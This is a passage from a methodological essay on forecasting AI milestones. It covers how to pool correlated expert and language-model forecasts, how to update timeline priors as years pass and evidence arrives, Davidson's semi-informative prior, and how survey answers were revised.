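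Analysts can choose a plausible range for *ρ*, the correlation between experts' errors, by dividing a typical error into its sources. If they think unforeseeable events account for 20% to 40% of its variance, and common reading and data for another 10% to 30%, *ρ* lies between 0.3 and 0.7. These percentages are guesses, but other people can see and dispute them, which is harder when a report mentions only that its experts may not be independent.

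So far the correlation has changed only the width of the forecast, because the prior was flat. If an official starts with an informative prior, the correlation also changes the median, because the official should defer less to experts whose errors are more correlated. For example, if the prior has a median of 50 years and a standard deviation of 1 in log time, the panel's forecast lowers the median to about 21 years with independent errors, 24 with a *ρ* of 0.4 and 26 with a *ρ* of 0.6.

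An organiser who does not want to defend any value of *ρ* can use the linear pool, whose width does not shrink as the panel grows. If the twenty experts' own curves have a standard deviation of 0.8, and their medians are spread as they would be with *ρ* at 0.4, the pool's 90% interval is roughly 4 to 105 years. This is wider than the 5 to 75 years from a single expert, because the pool adds the experts' disagreement to their own uncertainty. The pool is too cautious if the experts judge their own uncertainty accurately, but most of the experts in Cooke's studies did not.

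## Language models as panellists and as shared tools

Language models offer a cheap way to enlarge an expert panel. A study in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) collected forecasts from three models on 568 questions and cost about $20 to $30. A three-round Delphi with people typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). But simulated experts share errors, and human panelists who consult the same model can pick up its mistakes. This limits the benefit of a larger panel, because twenty experts who share errors can be little more informative than two independent ones.

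### Simulated panels

In the simplest design, an organiser asks many copies of one model the same question and gives each copy a persona, which is an instruction to answer as, say, a macroeconomist. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, built such a panel to help judge safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to deploy. They ran 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in 40 roles. After each round, every copy received the panel's answers and summary statistics. The rounds ended when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after the fifth round.

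Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters and was better calibrated, even though the humans' forecasts sometimes drew on more than six months of later news. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without separating likely events from unlikely ones. If 35 of the 100 events happened, for example, a forecaster who gave every event a 35% chance would be perfectly calibrated.

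The panel's final figure was an average weighted towards the copies whose answers varied least between rounds. This method favours a copy that failed to update on a good argument as much as one that was right the first time.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely various objections to a safety case were to hold up. It gave a 71% probability to one objection, that cyber risks may outpace monitoring. Over ten repetitions, the results had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 points, and Barrett and colleagues present this consistency as a benefit. But repetition can only detect random variation, and a model that overrates a risk will probably overrate it in all ten runs.

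In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to simulate a whole panel of five experts. The simulated experts discussed Germany's energy transition to 2050, scored how 15 factors affect one another, and had to agree on each item. Ross and Ross instructed them to be argumentative and not to converge too quickly. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so a reader can trace how the panel reached each score.

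Ross and Ross tested the resulting scenarios by changing the panel's scores at random and counting how often a scenario remained consistent. This measures how much a scenario depends on the exact scores, but it does not reveal whether the original scores were mistaken. The panel also lacks the private first answers of a Delphi, because one model writes all five parts in a single conversation and produces each expert's opinion after the previous ones. Ross and Ross mention the alternative of using a different model for each expert.

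Other designs mix models and people. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro alongside small panels of senior experts. The model reproduced 95% of the conclusions that earlier expert panels published, though it lacked the experts' practical experience. Its training data may have included those conclusions or the literature behind them, so the match is weak evidence of independent judgment.

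Models can also do the organiser's work. In *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, one model answered as the experts and wrote the questions for the next round. Nello's *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* compares the two kinds of revision in a Delphi on RNA-based medicines. A model that summarises a human panel's comments can slant them as easily as a human editor can, so organisers should attach the original comments here too.

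### What averaging removes

Barrett and colleagues wanted varied opinions, so they set the model's temperature to 1.5. Temperature controls how often a model chooses less likely words. At 0, copies of the model answered too much alike, and at 2 the answers were useless.

Raising the temperature makes the copies disagree, but it does not give them different information. Averaging many copies removes the random differences between them (sampling noise) but leaves the error they share, as it does with people. Suppose a model forecasts the waiting time for a milestone, and the error its copies share has a standard deviation of 0.7 in log time. The table shows how doubling the sampling noise affects a panel of 50 copies.

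| Sampling noise | Typical error of one copy | Typical error of the average | Error correlation | Effective number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.06 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 2.2 |

Adding noise to the simulated experts' forecasts lowers the correlation between their errors and raises the effective number of experts, but it makes the panel's average slightly less accurate. The effective number rises because it compares the panel with one of its own members, and the noise makes each member less accurate. Wide disagreement or weakly correlated errors among simulated experts are therefore not evidence that the panel is accurate.

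Personas can add useful information as well as noise. A model told to answer as a specialist in chip supply may mention a shortage that its default answer leaves out. But every persona draws on the same training, so if the training data exaggerate recent progress in robotics, answers given as an economist and as an engineer may both reflect the exaggeration. An organiser can test whether personas help by comparing their average forecast with the average of the same number of samples without personas, on questions that have already resolved. If the two averages are equally accurate, the personas have changed individual answers without improving the average.

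Disagreement between copies may still help identify questions that the panel gets wrong. In the Metaculus test, the copies tended to disagree more on those questions, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). Dalkey had found a similar relationship among students. A wide spread is therefore a reason for caution, but copies can also agree because they share a mistake.

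### How alike different models are

A panel of models from several developers should have more varied errors than 50 copies of one model. To measure this variation, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. Among 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, the average pair did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

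Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Some of the matches are still hard to explain this way. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

Kim and colleagues then estimated which shared features predict agreement on wrong answers. Having the same developer added about 7 percentage points to the rate of agreement on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. Having the same base architecture added about 8 points on the first leaderboard, the only one with data on architecture. On the second leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models did.

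Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for chance. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, *κ* is 0.42. For two models with 90% accuracy, the expected agreement is 81.3%, so 80% agreement would give a *κ* slightly below zero. The full version of *κ* also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models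 that are each split almost evenly between the same two answers are not treated as disagreeing completely.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. An organiser who recruits the three most accurate models may therefore get three whose mistakes are among the most similar. Unusual architectures do not seem to be enough to prevent this.

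Language models may make similar errors because of overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning or similar architecture. Spiro suggests all three but did not separate their effects. Faulty answer keys could also make models look more alike than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. On some of these, every model chose the same answer, which may in some cases have been right.

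### Shared errors in forecasts

Spiro measured the correlation between models' errors on forecasts instead of test questions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, each estimated probabilities for 568 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Some outcomes had probably leaked into the training data, but excluding the questions that looked affected barely changed the average, which was then 0.78.

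Spiro puts the effective size of the three-model panel at about 1.3. With a correlation *ρ* of 0.77, the usual formula gives 1.2 for three models and approaches 1.3 as more are added. Averaging the three would reduce the error variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent.

Part of this correlation comes from bad luck that any forecaster would share. Suppose every event in a set has a 20% chance of happening, and two forecasters' estimates of that chance are each off by about 10 percentage points, independently of each other. Measured against the outcomes, their errors have a correlation of 0.94, because both forecasters are far off whenever an event happens. Spiro compares the models' correlation of 0.77 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but the human figures come from a 2014 paper and so cover different questions, whose outcomes may have depended less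 on luck.

Luck explains only part of the error that the models shared. The published figures imply that a typical pair of models had about 0.125 of squared error in common. The Metaculus community had an average squared error of 0.084 on the same questions, so no more than about that much was unavoidable with the information people had. Better-informed forecasters could therefore have avoided at least a third of the shared error.

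None of these measurements gives a value of *ρ* for milestone dates. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, which its writers may have designed to be tempting, while a date can be wrong by any number of years in either direction. As with human experts, the correlation is likely to be higher for forecasts decades ahead. Models also learn from public text that includes earlier timelines, so a model that gives 2047 for HLMI may only be repeating ESPAI's 2023 result.

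### The case for model panels

The best results for simulated panels come from questions about the present. Lorenz and Fritz gave panels of five personas the scores of various AI agents on three cybersecurity tests and asked them to estimate a missing score. With two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the panels' average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other agents. But when they hid the names of the agents and tests, the correlations between estimates and true scores within each type of task, which had ranged from 0.71 to 0.97, fell to between −0.40 and 0.30. The panels had relied mostly on information about particular agents that was already in the models, and no such information exists for a milestone in 2050.

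The panelists also gave a plausible range for each score, but these ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as calibrated intervals, a warning that would also apply to a simulated panel's 10% and 90% dates.

Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three studies of human experts, two on cybersecurity and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The panels agreed with the experts on most quantities. The largest differences were in open-ended counts and long-range extrapolations, and a milestone date is a long-range extrapolation. The models' written reasons helped them trace one persistent gap to an ambiguous question, which they reworded and asked again. An organiser could also use a simulated panel to find badly worded questions before sending them to people.

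Spiro summarises the steady improvement of language models at forecasting. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues found that models with access to retrieved information approached human accuracy on yes-or-no questions. In Metaculus's 2024 and 2025 tournaments, AI systems kept improving but remained behind the best human forecasters. Flahavan argues in a personal essay, *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, that research has brought automated superforecasting within reach, or nearly so. Such tests can only use questions that have already resolved. An organiser can learn from them whether models can forecast next year's benchmark scores, which would be useful, but not whether they can predict when every job will be automated.

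All three of Spiro's models overestimated the probability of "yes" outcomes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The excess was about 25 points on technology questions, though there were only about two dozen such questions. If the same bias affected AI milestones, a model panel's dates would be too early, and adding more models with that bias would not correct them.

### Human panels that consult the same model

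A human panellist may use a language model to look up a fact, criticise an argument or suggest a date. If several panellists ask the same model for a date, their pooled forecast can become less accurate even if each panellist's own forecast becomes more accurate.

In the earlier panel of twenty experts, each expert's error has a standard deviation of 0.8 in log time, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.4. Suppose a language model is as accurate as one of these experts and its errors have the same correlation with theirs. Each expert asks the model for a date, then gives the midpoint, in log time, between that date and their own.

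| | Without the model | Halfway to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of one expert | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Spread of the experts' answers | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Typical error of the panel's average | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Each expert benefits from the model's second opinion, but because everyone gets the same one, that single opinion ends up with half of the panel's total weight. A model of this quality should have the weight of a twenty-first expert, or about 5%. The organiser might also mistake the narrower spread of answers for a growing consensus. If the pooled date were 20 years away and the organiser still assumed a correlation of 0.4, the 90% interval would be about 10 to 41 years, when it should be about 7 to 53.

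If the model were better, with half the error variance of an expert, the same halfway moves would instead reduce the panel's typical error from 0.52 to 0.49. The effect therefore depends on how good the model is at this kind of forecast, which nobody can yet measure for distant milestones.

Research on assisted forecasters has looked at individual accuracy. In a 2024 paper that Spiro cites, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues reported that language-model assistants improve people's forecasts. The table shows why this improvement is not enough to decide whether a panel should use such assistants.

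Spiro tested whether language models had influenced a whole crowd's forecasts, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He compared the community's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved towards the probabilities that language models give, but also towards the true outcomes. After he adjusted for the movement towards the outcomes, the remaining shift towards the models was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Where a model differed from the community by 40 percentage points, the estimate implies that the community moved about 1 point towards the model, with a 95% interval from −1 to 3.

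This is weak evidence that forecasters resist the influence of models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Spiro says about 500 questions would be enough, but the study's standard error implies that an 80% chance would require about 1,300. The second forecast also came only a few months after the release, and Spiro measured the pull towards models that forecasters could not have used at the time. Metaculus users are also experienced forecasters, and the community forecast is a median, so a minority of users copying a model would hardly move it.

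Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models were too confident. Across five subjects, the pattern of human errors had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' pattern before ChatGPT, but the resemblance disappeared afterwards. Five subjects are too few to support a conclusion about the change. But if models did learn their biases from human writing, as Spiro suggests, consulting one may confirm an expert's existing mistake.

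### Recording the use of models

Organisers can't prevent panellists from using language models, and a ban would lose the facts that models help people find. They can keep the models' effects visible by collecting two answers from each panellist before anyone sees the group's summary. Panellists first give quantiles and reasons in a short session without AI tools, then answer again after taking as long as they like with their usual tools. If the second answer came after the group feedback, the organiser could not separate the model's influence from that of the group median.

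When panellists give their second answer, they should record which model and version they used, whether it searched the web, and whether they asked it for facts, criticism or a date. They should also save the model's reply, since developers often replace models. The organiser can put the milestone question to the same models several times for comparison. If a model's typical date is 2040 and three panellists move from 2036, 2046 and 2070 to 2038, 2043 and 2055, each has moved exactly halfway to the model's date. The organiser might then pool their first answers and add the model as one more panellist. If someone moved because the model led them to a report on chip production, they have learned something, and the organiser can send that report to the whole panel to check.

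The first answer will not be completely independent of AI. An expert who has discussed timelines with a chatbot for a year has already been influenced by it, so the organisers should also ask about regular use. They have to rely on panellists' honesty, and people are more likely to report using models if they know it will not disqualify them.

Spiro recommends a randomised experiment that gives only some forecasters AI assistance. On a large panel, the organisers could include seed questions and estimate *ρ* separately for the two groups. If assistance lowered individual errors but raised *ρ*, they could calculate whether the panel as a whole had become more accurate.

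## Updating the timeline prior as time passes and evidence arrives

A pooled curve records what the panel believed when its members answered. Anyone who later uses it as a prior has to update it, both as years pass without the milestone and as news about AI arrives.

### Years without the milestone

Suppose *s* years have passed since the forecast and the milestone has not arrived. The probability that it arrives by a later time *t* is now

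P(arrival by *t* | none by *s*) = [*F*(*t*) − *F*(*s*)]/[1 − *F*(*s*)].

The numerator is the original curve's probability for the period between *s* and *t*. The denominator is its total probability for all dates after *s*, including "never".

The Weibull curve fitted earlier to dates of 5, 20 and 50 years puts only 5% probability on the first three years, so three years without the milestone hardly change it. Its median moves from 20.4 to 21.6 years after the start.

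| Eventless years | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Wait from then to the 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.4 | 50.0 | 20.4 years |
| 3 | 6.8 | 21.6 | 50.9 | 18.6 years |
| 10 | 12.8 | 26.0 | 54.3 | 16.0 years |
| 20 | 22.3 | 33.9 | 60.6 | 13.9 years |

(Dates are in years after the original forecast.)

Each year that passes without the milestone moves the expected date later by less than a year, so the expected remaining wait shrinks. This happens because the chance of arrival in a given year, if the milestone has not arrived before, rises on this curve from about 2.4% after three years to 4.5% after twenty. That rise follows from the shape of the Weibull that passes through the respondent's answers, and nobody asked the respondent whether they believed it.

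A lognormal curve with the same quartiles roughly agrees with the Weibull after 20 years without the milestone, with remaining waits of 14 and 15 years. After 40 years, the Weibull's wait has shrunk to under 12 years, while the lognormal's has grown to more than 18. A facilitator can find out which curve better fits the expert's view by asking, "If it still hasn't happened after 40 years, how much longer would you expect to wait?"

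An expert who assigns some probability to "never" should also raise that probability as years pass without the milestone. If it starts at 20% and the Weibull describes the remaining 80%, it rises to 33% after twenty such years.

### An intermediate result

News about AI changes a pooled forecast mainly by shifting weight from some panellists to others. In the earlier example, two experts with medians of 10 and 40 years had equal weights. The early expert gave the milestone an 8% chance of arriving in the first five years, and the late expert gave it almost none. If those years pass without the milestone, the early expert's weight falls from 50% to 48%.

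Suppose that during the same five years a robot learns to do every job in an ordinary warehouse. The probability of this was 0.6 on the early expert's view and 0.2 on the late expert's. Both figures must assume that the milestone itself had not arrived, because the calculation has already counted the years without it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the two views by the likelihood ratio, 0.6/0.2 = 3. The odds on the early view rise from 0.92 to 2.75, a weight of 73%.

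The median of the pooled forecast moves from 21.4 to 13.1 years after the start, and the chance of the milestone in the following five years rises from 22% to 33%. Both changes come entirely from the new weights, because the calculation leaves each expert's curve unchanged. In practice the experts might revise their curves too, and the organisers would do better to ask for those revisions than to guess them.

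The result depends on the likelihoods only through their ratio, so a small error in the lower one matters most. If the early view's probability stays at 0.6:

| Probability on the late view | Likelihood ratio | Weight of the early view | Pooled median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 48% | 21.4 years |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 58% | 16.7 years |
| 0.2 | 3 | 73% | 13.1 years |
| 0.1 | 6 | 85% | 11.7 years |

If two analysts disagree only about whether the late expert would have given the robot a 20% or a 40% chance, their estimated dates end up more than three years apart.

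If the robot had not appeared, the organisers would have had to update on that too. The likelihoods would have been 0.4 and 0.8, the early view's weight would have fallen to 31%, and the pooled median would have risen to about 30 years. Missing results attract less attention than new ones, so organisers may overlook them. If they update whenever AI passes a test but not when an expected success fails to appear, their forecasts will drift towards early dates even if they calculate each update correctly.

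### Where the likelihoods come from

The best source for the likelihood ratio is the panel's own forecasts, collected before the evidence arrives. In its eighth wave, LEAP asked panellists for AGI dates and for the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The organisers could split the panellists into halves with earlier and later AGI dates, then compare the probabilities each half gives to a particular task length. The ratio of those probabilities would be the likelihood ratio, fixed before anyone knows the result. An analyst who estimates it afterwards may come to believe that one view made the result obvious and the other made it impossible.

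The little evidence available suggests that such ratios may often be close to 1. *Forecasting AI Progress* compared researchers' 50% dates for human-level machine intelligence with their 50% dates for nearer milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and found no significant correlation. It could have missed a modest correlation, because each person forecast only three of the nearer milestones. But if people who expect human-level AI soon don't expect the nearer milestones any sooner than people who expect it later, both groups will give a near-term result about the same probability. The result can then surprise the whole panel without favouring either group's timeline.

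Organisers can also estimate likelihoods with an explicit model, by running it under fast and slow assumptions and counting how often the result appears by a given date. These estimates are only as reliable as the model. If organisers have only their own judgment, they should publish a range of likelihood ratios, as in the table.

### Counting evidence once

The likelihood ratio of 3 is right only if the experts did not know about the warehouse robot when they forecast. Suppose the organisers rerun the panel after the robot appears, and the panellists take it into account and settle on 73% for the early view. If an analyst then applies the ratio to the new forecast, the robot is counted twice, and the weight rises to 89% without any new evidence. This mistake is easy to make because the analyst's list of recent developments usually overlaps heavily with the panellists' reasons for their forecasts.

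It can be hard to tell what panellists knew when they made their forecasts. LEAP's eighth wave was open from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When it opened, the longest task that a model could complete with 80% success, on METR's measure, took people 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, at 3.1 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Only panellists who answered on or after 8 May could have seen the new figure. Updating the whole panel's forecast on that figure would count it twice for anyone who had already considered it, but leaving it out would ignore it for everyone else.

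Organisers can prevent most of these mistakes by recording when each panellist answered and when that panellist could first have known each piece of evidence. They then update a panellist's curve only on evidence that came after the answer. For the METR result, they would update only the curves of people who answered before 8 May, then pool all the curves. If they have just the pooled curve, they should use only evidence from after the survey closed, though this loses a little information. Staff at AI companies need a separate question, since they may know a result weeks before it is public.

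The rule also covers the passing of time. A panel that answers in 2026 already knows that seventy years of AI research have not produced human-level AI, so only years without it after the panel answers count as new evidence.

### A prior built from failures and reference classes

A prior can also start from those seventy years instead of from experts' opinions. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asks what someone isolated since 1956, when the field began, should believe about when AGI will arrive. Each year this person learns only how much effort and computing power have gone into AI, and that AGI has not arrived. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

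The simplest answer is Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of that chance is equally likely at the start. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, that is 1/66, and the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But in 1956 the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% in the first ten, which few people would accept for any ambitious research project.

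Davidson keeps the trials but changes the starting point. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/*γ*, the chance in the next year after *n* failures is

1/(*γ* + *n*/*α*),

where *α* controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. A small *α* means that the forecaster was unsure how hard the problem would be and so learns a lot from each failure. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With *α* at 1, the yearly chances combine neatly, and the probability of success within the next *m* years is *m*/(*γ* − 1 + *n* + *m*). A first-year chance of 1/300 therefore gives 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%, by 2036.

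Everything then hangs on the first-year chance, which Davidson estimates from four reference classes, or groups of comparable cases:

| Reference class | What it suggests for the first-year chance |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Between 1/3000 and 1/50, with 1/300 as a conservative estimate |
| Transformative technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or too many would be due at once |
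| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

He considers the top row the most relevant and the mathematical conjectures the least relevant, although they have the best data. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. This range gives probabilities of 1.5% to 9% for 2036.

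Effort on AI has not been constant, so Davidson also defines trials by growth in research inputs, which gives more trials per year when those inputs grow quickly. If a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI, the central estimate for 2036 rises to 8%. If it is a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest system, the estimate rises to about 15%, partly because he then gives weight to a start much later than 1956.

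Davidson combines the versions by giving each one a weight, then lowering the weights of those that put more probability on AGI before 2020. The same calculation lowered the early expert's weight to 48%. For example, if versions with first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 start with equal weights, 64 years without AGI change the weights to 7%, 36% and 56%. His overall probability of AGI, which includes an initial 10% weight on AGI being impossible, is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he finds reasonable give probabilities from 1% to 18% by 2036.

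In this calculation, past failure sharply lowers the estimated chance of success only for a forecaster who initially expected quick success. It cuts Laplace's yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66, but lowers a starting chance of 1/1000 only to 1/1064. The common argument that success must be far off because AI researchers have failed for so long is therefore mistaken. Anyone who now gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must have thought from the start that it would probably take many centuries.

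One objection to the simple model is that it makes 1957, its first year, the most likely year for AGI to arrive, when nobody could have built it then. Davidson tested versions in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these versions, the yearly chance of success starts very low, climbs for decades and then slowly declines. After about fifty years it is within a factor of two of the simple model's, if both give the same probability of success in the first hundred years. These versions don't assume how many steps remain, so they allow for the possibility that only one is left. Someone who knows that several are left should give a lower probability.

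Davidson also calculated that if 2025 ended without AGI, the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. He meant this as an adjustment for readers in 2021 who could already rule out the next few years, but it is now an ordinary update. Most of the fall comes from having 11 years left instead of 16. Anyone using the model today should also replace its forecasts of research effort and computing power with the actual figures since then.

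### Combining the two priors

The panel and the reference classes disagree widely. Epoch AI put both on the same scale in its review of timelines:

| Source | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's semi-informative prior | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| ESPAI, 2022 edition | 12% | 40% | 74% |

The disagreement is larger than it looks because the two milestones are defined differently. ESPAI's covers every task, including physical ones, so it should arrive later than Davidson's, but the researchers expect it much sooner.

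Treating the panel's estimate and Davidson's as independent makes the combined probability too low, because it counts the reasons for doubt they share twice. For 2050, the odds are 0.67 on the panel's figure and 0.12 on Davidson's. Multiplying them gives a probability of 8%, lower than either source's.

The panel's forecasts and Davidson's prior are not independent, because the panellists know nearly everything that goes into the prior. They know when the field began, that it has not succeeded, and roughly how fast it is growing. Epoch AI describes explicit models as "prior-forming" and people's judgments as "posterior-forming", and notes that people may already use the models to form their judgments. Davidson deliberately left out AI researchers' beliefs about timelines and everything about what AI systems can do. The dependence therefore runs mainly one way, so an official can sensibly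 start from Davidson's prior and ask how much the panel's additional knowledge should move it.

To get from 11% to the panel's 40%, the odds have to rise by a factor of 5.4. Accepting the panel's figure therefore means accepting that what the researchers know about present-day AI is 5.4 times as likely if the milestone will arrive by 2050 as if it won't. An official who finds that too strong can use part of the factor:

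combined odds = Davidson's odds × (panel's odds/Davidson's odds)^*w*.

The formula is the weighted geometric mean of the panel's odds and the official's own, with weights of *w* and 1 − *w*. As *w* rises from 0 to 1, the result moves from the official's own probability to the panel's. At 0.5, the probability for 2050 is 22%. Because the weights add up to 1, information the two sources share counts only once.

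The choice of *w* depends on whether the panellists used the historical record, which their written reasons may show. If most of them discuss how long comparable technologies took, *w* should be close to 1, since Davidson's prior adds no new information. If they discuss only the latest models, a lower value may be justified. Shared errors are another reason to lower *w*, because a factor of 5.4 is a lot to accept from a panel that may be only as informative as two or three independent experts.

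Waiting will not quickly show which source is right. An official who starts with 50% weight on each would raise the weight on Davidson's prior to only 52% if the milestone has not arrived by 2030, and to only 60% if it has not arrived by 2050.

### How the same people revise

Bayes' rule describes how panellists should revise their forecasts, but organisers have to ask the same people twice to see how they actually revise them. Very few surveys of AI timelines have done this.

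In 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* contacted all 352 researchers who had answered ESPAI in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers on HLMI. Over a little more than three years, this group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it may not reflect a real change in the group's views.

The passing of time explains almost none of the change in these researchers' 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2016 they gave HLMI only a 0.6% chance of arriving by 2025, so ruling out the years up to 2019 should have moved their 50% date by no more than two or three months.

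Splitting the group by the form of the question makes the shift harder to interpret:

| Form of the question | People | 2016 median answer | 2019 median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 27 | 47 years (2063) | 40 years (2059) |
| Probability within 40 years | 22 | 22% (by 2056) | 10% (by 2059) |

The forecasts of people who gave years moved slightly earlier, if at all. People who gave probabilities cut them by more than half, even though the deadline in the question had moved three years later. That change is statistically significant (*p* = 0.026), but not after correcting for the number of comparisons in the table. The organisers had assigned the question forms at random, so if news about AI had caused the revision, it should have moved both groups' forecasts in the same direction. With so few people, differences in who replied are a more likely explanation.

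Forecasts of nearer milestones did move in that period. Researchers surveyed in 2019 gave earlier dates than a separate 2016 sample for 13 of 18 milestones, including a date almost 25 years earlier for a machine-written bestseller. They did so even though they were asked when a milestone would be achieved and made public, a stricter condition than the 2016 one of being feasible. Yet the 50% date for human-level AI was 2058 in one sample and 2060 in the other. The shift in forecasts for milestones such as novels and songs did not carry over to the long-range forecast, which fits the lack of correlation between the two kinds of forecast.

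LEAP's larger matched group of 264 experts and superforecasters forecast in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

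Of these people, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. A shift of less than one point could still be a meaningful change, because one point is the whole distance between electricity and agriculture. The superforecasters' average shift was 0.39. The large moves are more surprising, because about 40 people rose by more than a point and 29 fell by more than a point over the same nine months, with access to the same news. If large moves were equally likely in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

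Some of those 69 people probably changed their minds for good reasons. Others may have forgotten what they said the year before and given a fresh guess. The organisers could measure this random variation by asking part of the panel the same question again after two weeks, when little has changed. Without that measurement, nobody can tell how much of an individual revision is a response to evidence. The group averages are more trustworthy because random changes largely cancel. But they concern the size of AI's impact by 2040, and there is no way to convert a rise of 0.2 points into a number of years on an AGI forecast.

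### The shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys

In the field's best-known revision, ESPAI's date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 edition to 2047 a year later. A year without HLMI could only have pushed the date later, by some months at most, so a forecaster updating from 2060 would have needed evidence of faster progress to reach 2047.

The evidence for this shift would not have needed to be strong. On Epoch AI's figures, the 2022 curve reaches 12% in 2030 and 40% in 2050, which puts it at roughly 36% in 2047. The shift looks large in years because the curve is nearly flat there. Raising 36% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, meaning developments about 1.8 times as likely if the milestone arrives by 2047 as if it arrives later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and it is easy to believe that this and the models that followed were evidence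 of that strength.

An analyst can calculate a likelihood ratio from any shift in a forecast, whether the cause was evidence, publicity or a change of mood, so the ratio does not show that the researchers updated on evidence. Even if opinion in the field did change, the cause may have been newcomers with different views, while existing researchers kept theirs. The surveys have no matched answers from the same people to separate these explanations, and respondents in 2022 were not asked how a much better chatbot would affect their forecast.

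Although the 13-year shift is therefore poor evidence of how AI researchers came to their 2023 beliefs, it is good evidence of what those beliefs were, which is enough for someone who wants a prior. The 2023 respondents knew nearly everything the 2022 respondents had known, plus another year of developments, so their curve should replace the older one. Averaging the two would give weight to outdated opinion, and updating the 2023 curve on the release of ChatGPT would count that event twice.

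## Scoring the forecasts against what happened

Replacing the 2022 ESPAI curve with the 2023 one makes a prior more current, but checking whether either curve is accurate requires comparing forecasts with events. Neither HLMI nor FAOL has happened yet, so the record consists of shorter-term questions that have resolved, meaning the organisers have settled the answer by a rule they set beforehand.

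### Scores for a distribution over dates

The hit rate of an expert's intervals is the easiest score to understand, but an expert can get a perfect score dishonestly. An expert asked for 80% intervals can reach an 80% hit rate by giving a range of a thousand years on four questions out of five and a range of one day on the fifth.

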